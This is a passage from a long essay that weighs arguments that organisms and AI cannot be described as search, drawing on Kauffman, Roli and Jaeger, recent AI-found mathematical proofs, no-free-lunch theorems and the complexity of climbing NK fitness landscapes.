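Evolution provides many examples of the first step. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, describe how water got into the lungs of some early fish. A sac that holds both air and water can help a fish tell whether it is neutrally buoyant, and the lung evolved into a swim bladder. Feathers kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly.

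Their example for the second step is an engine block. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight cannot deduce from this that its corners will crack coconuts or that its cylinders will hold wine bottles. An object's uses also depend on what else exists, so nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical circuit in 1265.

Kauffman calls the possibilities one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Each new thing changes it. For example, once fish have swim bladders, bacteria can evolve to live in them. In *A third transition in science?* (2023), Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody can deduce what the adjacent possible contains, and so nobody can assign probabilities to its contents. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Kauffman, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil had already concluded that no physical law determines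 the course of evolution.

### Whether uses form a set

Kauffman and Roli's boldest claim is that set theory does not apply to affordances. Under one of its axioms, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Nobody can prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses, so Kauffman and Roli conclude that the axiom fails here. They also say the uses have no order and therefore cannot be numbered. Without sets or numbers, there could be no equations, geometry or calculus of new affordances. In their 2023 paper they call this "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration".

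The argument is not convincing as it stands. The axiom defines what it means for two sets to be the same, but doesn't require anyone to be able to check whether they are. Mathematicians regularly reason about sets that no procedure can list, such as the set of all computer programs that never stop. Nor do the uses need a natural order to be listed. Surnames have none, but a phone book lists them alphabetically, and written descriptions of uses could be listed the same way.

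A better reason for doubt is that "use" is vague. Opening a tin of white paint and opening a tin of blue paint could count as one use of a screwdriver or two, so the number of uses is indefinite until someone decides how to count them. But this shows only that a space of uses depends on how someone describes them, just as the search efficiency K depends on the choice of space.

Kauffman and Roli also point out that the universe will never produce most of the things that are physically possible. There are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 amino acids long. Kauffman and Roli calculate that if all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe each made one protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, making every possible protein once would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe, although their figures actually give 10¹²⁰ times. Either way, the example shows that a space can be well defined but too large to explore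 in full.

### What a search needs

The third step sets too strict a requirement for search. Newell and Simon's account requires only a generator and a test, and a generator can define a space without anyone listing its contents. For example, a few lines of code can print every text one character long, then every text two characters long, and so on. The output will eventually include every description of a use for a screwdriver that anyone ever writes.

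Jorge Luis Borges imagined something similar in his story *The Library of Babel*, about a library that holds every possible 410-page book, each with 1,312,000 characters drawn from 25 symbols. Kauffman and Roli mention the library to point out that a book differs from a random string of letters only because of the meaning a reader finds in it. That is true, and it shows that defining a space may be of little use. The library contains an accurate manual for every future invention that fits in 410 pages, but no usable guide to which books those are. The hard part is finding and recognising the good possibilities, as people who describe intelligence as search have always said.

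Evolution doesn't need a list of functions either. Genomes are strings of four chemical letters, and the space of all such strings includes the genome of every fish with a swim bladder. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), an earlier paper by Kauffman, explains that if a molecule happens to do something that helps its cell, and the change is heritable, natural selection will probably favour it. Selection tests the whole cell in its surroundings, so nobody has to say beforehand what the molecule might be for. Kauffman gives this as a reason why evolution follows no law, but it is also a good description of a search that generates variants and keeps the better ones.

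The unpredictable part of a fitness landscape is its heights. If an organism on the three-gene landscape found a new use for an organ, the fitness values in the table would change, but there would still be eight genotypes. Before fish existed, no biologist could have worked out the fitness of a genome that produces a swim bladder, because that fitness depends on water, predators and prey. Other species evolve too, so the heights keep changing. This is a strong objection to picturing evolution as a climb up a fixed landscape, but not to the idea that evolution searches.

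Kauffman and Roli consider a related objection, that a sufficiently detailed physical description of the universe would include every organism that could ever evolve. They reply that physics alone cannot explain why hearts exist. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce, so the explanation has to start with the whole animal. This is a reasonable view of explanation, but every heart is also an arrangement of particles, so a space of all such arrangements would include hearts even if physics cannot explain why they exist.

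### Prediction, representation and computation

The argument is strongest as a claim about prediction. Nobody who saw the first feathers could have foreseen flight, and Kauffman and Roli are right that this differs from ordinary uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette wheel doesn't know which number will come up, but knows the possible numbers. However, a search does not have to predict its results. Lehman and Stanley also hold that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal are unpredictable, and they responded by designing a different search algorithm.

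Roli and colleagues also identify a real problem with representation, the terms in which a program describes its world. They consider a planning program that has to open a coconut. It can work out that an engine block will do the job only if its data include the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable objects, and that coconuts are breakable. They also describe a number riddle in which the answer is the count of closed loops in the digits, so 8809 gives 6. A program that can only do arithmetic on the numbers will never find this rule, however long it runs.

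Roli and colleagues make the same criticism of Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Its digital organisms can evolve to feed on new resources, but only those the programmers had already made edible. Newell and Simon themselves said it was an open question how a system comes up with a suitable problem space. But a limit on programs with a fixed vocabulary applies to all programs only if no program can extend its vocabulary.

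In the most ambitious version of the argument, Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is beyond any Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run every program. One of their reasons is that algorithms work by deduction, so they can produce only what was already implicit in their starting point. Another is that an algorithm's inputs completely determine its outputs.

The first reason doesn't distinguish a machine's individual steps from what they achieve together. An evolutionary algorithm carries out each instruction exactly, but it reaches its final design by testing which variants score better, not by deducing it from earlier designs. The second reason doesn't account for memory. A program that keeps records can respond differently to the same input on different days.

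Roli and colleagues would answer that the result was still implicit in the program, as they say of surprising moves by chess computers. By that standard, an organism does something new only if its behaviour was not implicit in its own physical make-up and surroundings. The engine block example shows that an observer cannot deduce one use of an object from another, which is just as true when a machine finds the new use, but it does not show that organisms meet this standard.

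### Judging what is relevant

In Jaeger's version of the argument, an animal has to work out what its problem is, and which of the countless things around it matter, before it can search for a solution. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call this process relevance realization and believe that every organism does it, including bacteria. They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a "small world", where every problem is well defined, and a "large world", where clues are scarce, ambiguous or misleading. They hold that algorithms exist only in small worlds, where the problem of relevance never arises.

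Jaeger most recently stated this view in July 2026, on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026). He said that chess is a small world because its rules always determine which moves are legal, even though the number of possible moves is astronomical. For an animal in its environment, he said, "there is no search space", and the first task of an intelligent being is to define its problems. He traced the idea that intelligence is problem solving to Newell and Simon, and contrasted it with an older view of rationality as good judgement.

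He also said that current AI shows plenty of intelligent behaviour if intelligence is only problem solving, so his main objection is to that definition. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, had already accepted that algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn in some ways, but said they cannot use common sense, cope with ambiguity, set their own goals or create new ways of representing what they know.

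Jaeger thinks only organisms can judge what is relevant because only they have something at stake. A bacterium has to work to stay alive, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. Nothing is good or bad for a computer in this sense. He does not rule out a machine that maintains itself and has needs, but he thinks it would require radically different hardware, and he sees no sign of it yet.

He is right that someone has to define a problem before anyone can solve it, and definitions of intelligence that start from a given goal leave out this step. In Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, the environment supplies the rewards. But people can judge relevance without a personal stake, as a lawyer does when deciding which facts matter to a client's case. A machine might likewise judge what is relevant to a goal people give it.

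The bacterium did not choose its standards either. Jaeger describes innate behaviour as a store of past trial and error, accumulated through the deaths of earlier organisms. A bacterium therefore resembles a trained neural network in that an outer search shaped what each responds to. The bacterium's survival depends on its responses, which may well make it an agent in a sense that the network is not, but it is much less clear that this lets it discover things the network could not.

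Jaeger and colleagues' own account of relevance realization sounds like a search. They call it a Darwinian process in which an organism sets competing strategies against each other and repeatedly evaluates its progress towards a goal. They deny that any algorithm could fully capture it, because an organism's goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also changed themselves, but the tests they were given stayed fixed, so they do not show that a program can revise its goals.

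### Machines that learn in an open world

Roli and colleagues do not think a body would solve the problem. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. If it moves at random, it may bump into the block and discover that the corners are hard and sharp, and that it can push the block to the left. It has no way to know that only the first discovery is useful. If the solution takes several steps, there may be no sign of progress until the last one, so the robot has no slope to climb and can succeed only by luck.

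This is a real difficulty for animals as well as machines, because a crow in the same position would see no progress either. Roli and colleagues cite experiments in which crows solved multi-step tool problems. A crow may draw on earlier experience with sticks and stones, a tendency to play with objects, or a rough sense that hard things break brittle ones. A robot could have all of these. Roli and colleagues would reply that if the robot's program lets it infer the solution, the affordance was not new. That reply makes their claim very hard to test, because any success by a machine would count as proof that the possibility was already in the program.

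They similarly argue that when a neural network discovers unexpected patterns in data, the engineers implicitly defined everything it could find by choosing the data and the objective function. But the objective need not include any of the categories that the network forms to meet it. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, a criterion that does not refer to lungs or feathers. A camera's pixels also define a space of possible images without limiting a robot to objects its designers knew about, since the same grid can hold a photograph of something invented next year.

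GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose goals players have to discover for themselves, is some evidence against Jaeger, but he could fairly reply that a grid of coloured cells is still a small world. It is harder to say that about an AI agent that browses the internet or controls a robot in a home, because nobody specified its inputs in advance. The strongest remaining part of Jaeger's argument is that people still give such systems their tasks.

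### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has built two systems that search for programs instead of searching directly for answers. The first was FunSearch, published in December 2023. People gave it a program with one function to improve and a second program that scored the results. FunSearch took two earlier versions of the function from its store, usually good ones, and asked a language model to write a better one. It ran the new version, discarded it if it failed, and otherwise stored it with its score. The store was divided into separate groups, or "islands". From time to time, FunSearch emptied the worst half of them and refilled them from the best, so that it would not get stuck improving a single idea.

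FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. The problem starts with the 3⁸, or 6,561, points that have eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points with no such line, and the goal is to find the largest one. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections, far too many to check. FunSearch looked for a function that gave each point a priority, and a fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points this way, when the largest previously known had 496.

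AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It used a fast language model together with a stronger one, and could edit whole programs hundreds of lines long and optimise several scores at once. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution for about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

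One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

Both systems count as search on any definition, and nobody listed the possibilities for them. The space was all the programs a language model might write, and most of the skill lay in proposing good ones early, as Newell and Simon would have expected. So the third step of Kauffman's argument is wrong if it means that a search needs a list of possibilities. But people chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, as Roli and colleagues say they must. Gideoni and colleagues found that restating the problem helped most, which also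 gives Jaeger some support, since people did the restating.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In the July podcast, Jaeger also said that AI models were reaching a plateau. Over the following months they solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. One was how fast large matrices can be multiplied. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had reduced it to about 2.37. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

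In October 2026, an OpenAI model found methods for multiplying matrices with exponents arbitrarily close to 2.25. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof shows that any method for multiplying n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that is about 2.8 million. Kasanmascheff reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof that the exponent must be above 2 at all than by the figure of 2.25.

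The model's proof uses the problem of checking whether a list contains any repeated items, which seems unrelated to matrices. A network of simple operations can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring items. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, it would be possible to compress many of these networks below a lower limit on the size of any network that does the job, so the exponent cannot be below 9/4.

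That lower limit was itself a major discovery. Computer scientists had been trying since the early 1970s to show that a natural problem of this kind needs a circuit that grows faster than its input. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the model proved this for the repeated-items problem as a step towards the matrix result, and that OpenAI did not announce it as a discovery. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

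This episode supports both sides of the argument about relevance. The model identified a problem about lists as relevant to a problem about matrices, which is much like seeing that an engine block could crack a coconut. But people, not the model, recognised the importance of the intermediate result. OpenAI's researchers apparently missed its importance too, so the oversight is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines.

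### Old ideas and new ones

Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example of what algorithms cannot fully capture. They quote Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms and finding the light switch in each. They say each insight is an act of making meaning rather than a deduction. But Kauffman and Roli write that theorems contain no information beyond what is in the axioms. If that makes an AI system's proof mere deduction, then Wiles's proof is mere deduction too, since it also follows from axioms.

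AI systems can find new uses for existing mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a kind of grid was close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the model found a better arrangement using tools from algebraic number theory, an approach the mathematicians involved considered far-fetched.

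The mathematician Will Sawin explained why obvious attempts to use those tools would have failed. Taking larger and larger pieces of one number system, the natural approach, only leads back to Erdős's result. The model kept the scale fixed and moved to richer number systems. This is the kind of change of representation that Roli and colleagues said algorithms could not make. However, the model did not introduce a new technique, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced by SoylentNews.

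A similar result from the autumn concerned a 2011 conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis that quantum computers have no decisive advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no problems with random inputs. 72news.ru (2026) reports that David Turturean and colleagues at the start-up Physical Superintelligence used Claude Fable 5.2 to prove the conjecture. Ambainis had given up hope of solving the problem himself. Researchers at Stanford University, who wrote a fuller explanation of the proof, said it combined known ideas in a new and more complex way.

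The strongest evidence of new ideas comes from the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI published on 23 November. They answer a question Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, whether some formulas that are easy to define are impossible to calculate efficiently. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 matrix, each is a sum of 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, products. Because of its minus signs, the determinant can be calculated with a few thousand operations. The new proofs show that the permanent has no similar shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

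The two companies' models worked independently, and РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that their proofs appeared about six hours apart and took partly different approaches. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that many of the recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. It concludes that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. Many mathematicians would call a method that settles several old problems at once a new idea, even though mathematicians had long studied the geometry of tensors. The method led Aaronson to say that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

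### Who chooses the questions

Mathematics suits search unusually well because a program can check whether a proposed proof of an exact statement is correct. In principle, a program could find any proof by generating every possible text and checking each one. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so a system that finds long proofs must be extremely good at choosing what to try. The results do not show how the models made those choices.

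They show that a machine can find connections that specialists missed for decades. That contradicts the claim that algorithms cannot use something in a way nobody planned, unless everything that follows from the axioms counts as planned. They are weaker evidence about Jaeger's large world, where problems are not stated exactly and no program can check the answer.

People had also posed each of the main questions long before. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that an earlier OpenAI release contained solutions or partial progress on 372 major mathematical problems, which people had also posed long before. A model working on a proof does generate its own smaller questions, and one of those led to the discovery about repeated items, but the model generated that question to help answer one it had been given.

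The team at Physical Superintelligence thinks AI's next task is to ask ambitious new questions instead of answering old ones. A fair test would be to let a model choose what to investigate and see whether specialists decide to work on its questions without knowing where they came from. If they often did, it would be hard to argue that an algorithm can't judge what matters, at least in mathematics.

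## What mathematics says about how hard search is

The AI systems that found the new proofs are good at choosing what to try in mathematics, but a fully general searcher, which would be good at choosing what to try in any problem, cannot exist. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* by showing that all search methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible objective function. On that average, hill climbing finds high points no faster than blind search or a method that always moves downhill.

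The theorem covers problems with a finite number of possibilities and a finite number of heights. It measures search effort by how many different possibilities a method examines, so computing time and repeat visits don't count.

### A proof with three points

Suppose three points, A, B and C, each have a value of 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are eight possible objective functions. One method always examines A, then B, then C. Another starts with A, then goes to B if A is 1 and to C if A is 0.

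| Values of A, B, C | Fixed order finds | Adaptive method finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Each method's column contains all eight sequences exactly once, so any score based on the values found has the same average for both methods. Each method finds a 1 on its first look for four of the eight functions and within two looks for six. The adaptive method is one look faster when only C is 1 and one look slower when only B is 1.

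The same is true of any other method. Whatever values it has found so far, half of the functions that fit them have a 0 at any given unexamined point and half have a 1. The next value is therefore like a fair coin toss, whichever point the method picks.

The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. Shuffling the eight fitness values of the three-gene landscape among its genotypes can produce 40,320 arrangements. Across all of these arrangements, every method has to examine an average of 4.5 genotypes to find the one with a fitness of 2.0.

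### Why structure matters

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every objective function is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that for a set of equally likely functions, all search methods have the same average performance if and only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives another function in the set.

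Very few sets of functions meet this condition. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 possible sets do. With ten points, the share is about one in 10³⁰⁵. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* argues that the problems people care about, though not random sets of functions, are also unlikely to meet it. For example, swapping two lessons in a school timetable usually changes the number of clashes only slightly. Shuffling the clash counts among all the timetables would destroy that pattern. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) shows that local search can beat blind search when neighbours tend to have similar fitness.

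Wolpert and Macready knew that real problems have structure, but argued that structure helps only if the choice of method reflects it. Suppose the values in the three-point example never fall from A to C, which leaves the functions 000, 001, 011 and 111. Starting at C finds a 1 immediately for three of these four functions, while starting at A does so for only one. But someone who knows that the values are in order, without knowing the direction, has no reason to start at C.

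### Simple patterns in real data

A general method would therefore need to exploit structure that many problems share. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data share a tendency to be simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which Legg and Hutter also used to weight environments.

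Random data can almost never be compressed much. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is less than one in 500,000. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in a range of real datasets to well below their original size. They also converted tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, then used these to train networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks learned patterns that carried over to new data.

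Language models are also biased towards simplicity. GPT-3 gave simple number sequences much higher probabilities than complicated ones, and the bias was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained networks were biased towards simple continuations. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a bias towards simple answers can handle many different problems. Their experiments concern prediction, but the same reasoning applies to search, because a searcher has to predict which untried options are worth examining.

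### Where the first assumption comes from

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the theorem still applies if we justify this preference by the past success of simple explanations. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, past problems give no information about the next one.

They make the same point about evolution with an imaginary population. Each creature has a fixed rule that gives an answer from 0 to 18 for each number from 0 to 18. Each day has one number, and a creature survives only if its answer for that number is the number itself. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal proportions, the survivors all answer those three numbers correctly, but only one in 19 of them survives a fourth day with a new number. The same proportion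 survived the first day, so selection has not made the population any better at answering new numbers.

Real evolution did not start from such a population. Molecules can form simple computing machines, so simple rules were probably more common than complicated ones from the beginning. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a similar preference for short programs, but they measure length relative to the information a learner already has. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "text of *Hamlet*" specify the whole play.

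This partly answers the objection that program length depends on the programming language. They prove that another predictor can do better than their ideal learner only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. So if the world is not simple, no other method could do much better without having some of the answers built in. The proof does not show that the world is simple, and the ideal learner is not computable.

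### Whether general intelligence is possible

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that truly general intelligence is not feasible. Co-author Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, has called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". They say people seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

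Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he considers brains and large AI models general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time and memory are limited, so people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

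That answer is fair, because Hassabis's standard ignores speed. A program that tried every other program in turn would also be general in his sense, though useless in practice. But the theorem is a weak argument against a useful kind of generality. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, it holds only over all theoretically possible tasks, nearly all of which nobody would ever set.

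There are about a million strings of 20 bits, so nearly all functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each string take about a million bits to describe. The only way to state such a problem is, in effect, to list all its answers, which leaves nothing to search for. It therefore matters little if a search method does badly on these problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This assumes that work on one task doesn't help with others, but it often does when tasks share patterns. The theorem does rule out a searcher that succeeds without exploiting any regularity, as Newell and Simon's three conditions for intelligence had already implied.

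### Kauffman's NK model

How much structure a landscape needs is easier to study in a model with an adjustable amount of it. Kauffman developed the NK model in the late 1980s with Simon Levin and Edward Weinberger. It has N genes, each with two variants, 0 and 1. Each gene contributes to fitness by an amount that depends on its own variant and on those of K other genes:

F(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ and the K genes linked to gene i)

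Each fᵢ is a table with 2^(K+1) entries, which researchers usually fill with random numbers. Suppose K is 1 and gene 1 is linked to gene 2.

| Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Contribution of gene 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Changing gene 1 from 0 to 1 raises this contribution by 0.5 if gene 2 is 0, but lowers it by 0.5 if gene 2 is 1. If gene 1 affects no other contribution, this is sign epistasis.

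When K is 0, each gene has one variant that is always better, so the landscape has a single peak. About half the genes in a random genotype have the worse variant. An uphill walk corrects them one at a time, which takes N/2 steps on average.

When K is N − 1, every mutation changes every contribution, so the fitness of a genotype reveals nothing about the fitness of its neighbours. A genotype is a peak if it is the fittest in a group of N + 1, made up of itself and its N neighbours. With random fitnesses, the probability of that is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N genotypes, so the average number of peaks is

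2^N / (N + 1)

For 10 genes this is 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks. For 20 genes it is nearly 50,000.

### Short climbs to poor peaks

Adaptive walks get shorter as K increases, because there are more peaks to stop at. At K = N − 1, each step of a random adaptive walk halves, on average, the share of genotypes that are fitter than the current one. Once that share is well below 1/N, the current genotype probably has no fitter neighbour, so the length of the walk grows only with the logarithm of N. With 10 genes, a walk from a random genotype averages five steps at K = 0 and between two and three at K = 9. With 1,000 genes, it averages 500 steps at K = 0 and about seven at K = 999.

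These short climbs end at low peaks. If each gene's contribution is a random number between 0 and 1, a random genotype averages 0.5 per gene. With 1,000 genes, the single peak at K = 0 averages about 0.67 per gene, but a typical peak at K = 999 averages only about 0.53. Kauffman called this drop in peak height the complexity catastrophe.

High peaks can be reachable even when a landscape has many peaks. Srivastava and colleagues describe a result that, in completely random landscapes with many genes and four variants per gene, the average peak has an uphill path leading to it from about 53% of all genotypes. A walk from one of those genotypes may still take a different path and end somewhere else.

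Ruggedness is a poor predictor of navigability, even in theory. NK landscapes with a small K are less rugged than random landscapes, but uphill paths between distant genotypes almost disappear as N grows. A conflict among a few genes can block every long uphill path regardless of the other genes, whereas on a random landscape the obstacles change with the rest of the genotype.

### Climbs that take too long

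A search that never gets stuck can still fail if the climb takes too long, even on a landscape with one peak. The table shows a different three-gene landscape, with genotypes listed in an order that moves uphill one mutation at a time.

| Step | Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 3 |
| 3 | 010 | 4 |
| 4 | 011 | 5 |
| 5 | 111 | 6 |
| 6 | 101 | 7 |
| 7 | 001 | 8 |

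The only peak is 001, which is one mutation away from 000, but this climb visits all eight genotypes to reach it. With a fourth gene, a climb can visit all 16. It goes through the eight genotypes with the new gene at 0, changes that gene to 1, and then goes through the other eight in reverse order. With N genes, the longest climb takes 2^N − 1 steps, which is over a million for 20 genes.

Most methods would avoid this route. From 000, a greedy walk goes straight to 001, and a random adaptive walk takes about 3.1 steps on average. To show that a particular method is slow, researchers need a landscape on which that method takes a long route.

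The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev brought such landscapes into evolutionary theory in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), which adapted a result about random adaptive walks by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó. Their landscapes have one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, and every genotype has an uphill path to the peak of at most N steps. Yet a random adaptive walk from a random genotype almost certainly takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of N.

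Kaznatcheev later built single-peaked landscapes on which greedy walks take impractically long to reach the peak. Srivastava and colleagues quote his 2019 example of a landscape with just 120 genes, where reaching the peak would take longer than the age of the universe even if a new mutation spread through the whole population every second.

*When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Vazquez Alferez and Kaznatcheev, 2024) describes which landscapes are easy to search. One type that is easy for many methods is a "conditionally smooth" landscape, in which the genes have an order and each gene's better variant depends only on earlier genes.

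| Type of landscape | How long uphill search takes |
|---|---|
| No sign epistasis | At most N steps by any method |
| Genes interact in pairs that form a tree, with no loops | At most N(N + 1)/2 steps by any method |
| Conditionally smooth | Few steps for random walks and simulated annealing, but sometimes exponentially many for greedy walks |
| No reciprocal sign epistasis | A path of at most N steps exists, but many common methods can miss it and take far longer |

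When the number of steps is exponential in N, it multiplies by a roughly constant factor with each fixed increase in N. Greedy walks did better than random ones on the report's first three-gene landscape, but they can do much worse on a conditionally smooth one. They always take the largest immediate gain, so they may change the same genes back and forth many times before the earlier genes settle.

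### How hard it is to find any peak

Perhaps a cleverer method could find a peak quickly without climbing to it. Computer scientists study this question with a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem is in PLS if there are fast programs for three jobs:

1. Produce a candidate to start from.
2. Calculate a candidate's score.
3. Find a better neighbour, or report that there is none.

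"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Suppose a search improves a timetable one swap of lessons at a time, until no single swap would improve it further. Each step is fast, but there may be too many steps for the whole search to be fast.

The hardest problems in PLS are PLS-complete, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Kaznatcheev proved that finding a local peak on an NK landscape is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. When K is 0 or 1, a fast method can find even the global optimum.

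His proof translates a puzzle already known to be PLS-complete into genes. In the puzzle, each of several people will go to one of two dinners. Each wish on a list gives two alternatives, such as "Anna goes to the first dinner or Ben goes to the second", and is worth a certain number of points. A plan earns a wish's points if at least one of the alternatives comes true. The task is to find a plan whose score no single person can improve by switching dinners. Kaznatcheev represents each person and each wish by a gene. The contribution of a wish's gene depends on the genes of the two people in the wish, which is why K has to be 2. The peaks of the resulting landscape correspond exactly to the plans that no single switch improves.

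Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for PLS-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. This is because it is easy to check that a point is a local peak, so if P equalled NP, there would be a fast way to find one. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 do not establish either claim, because they concern calculations made up of additions and multiplications.

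Part of Kaznatcheev's result doesn't depend on this belief. On some NK landscapes with K = 2, there are starting genotypes from which every uphill path to any peak is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among fitter neighbours can get a population from there to a peak quickly.

### Slow climbs with few interactions

A simple network of interactions among genes can produce such landscapes. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, January 2026) describes landscapes on which every climb from one particular genotype is exponentially long, even though each gene interacts with only a few others.

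Kaznatcheev and Volgering measure how sparse the interactions are by pathwidth. To calculate it, one arranges the genes in a row of overlapping groups, so that genes that interact share at least one group and each gene appears only in consecutive groups. The pathwidth is one less than the smallest possible size of the largest group, so if that size is four, the pathwidth is three. Earlier examples had a pathwidth of at least four. They suspect that three is the lowest pathwidth at which every climb from some genotype can be exponentially long.

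The landscape is a chain of blocks with eight genes each. In each block, six genes make the climb longer and the other two control when those six change. Each extra block roughly doubles the length of the climb, so 50 more blocks multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

A program that has a description of the landscape can find the global optimum quickly. It works along the row one group at a time and keeps only the best result so far for each of the 16 or fewer combinations of variants in a group. It may pass over fitter neighbours, because it does not have to move uphill at each step. Much of the difficulty of the landscape therefore comes from the restriction to uphill moves. An engineer who knows how the parts interact can avoid that restriction, but natural selection cannot, because it has no description of the landscape.

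### Computation as a limit on evolution

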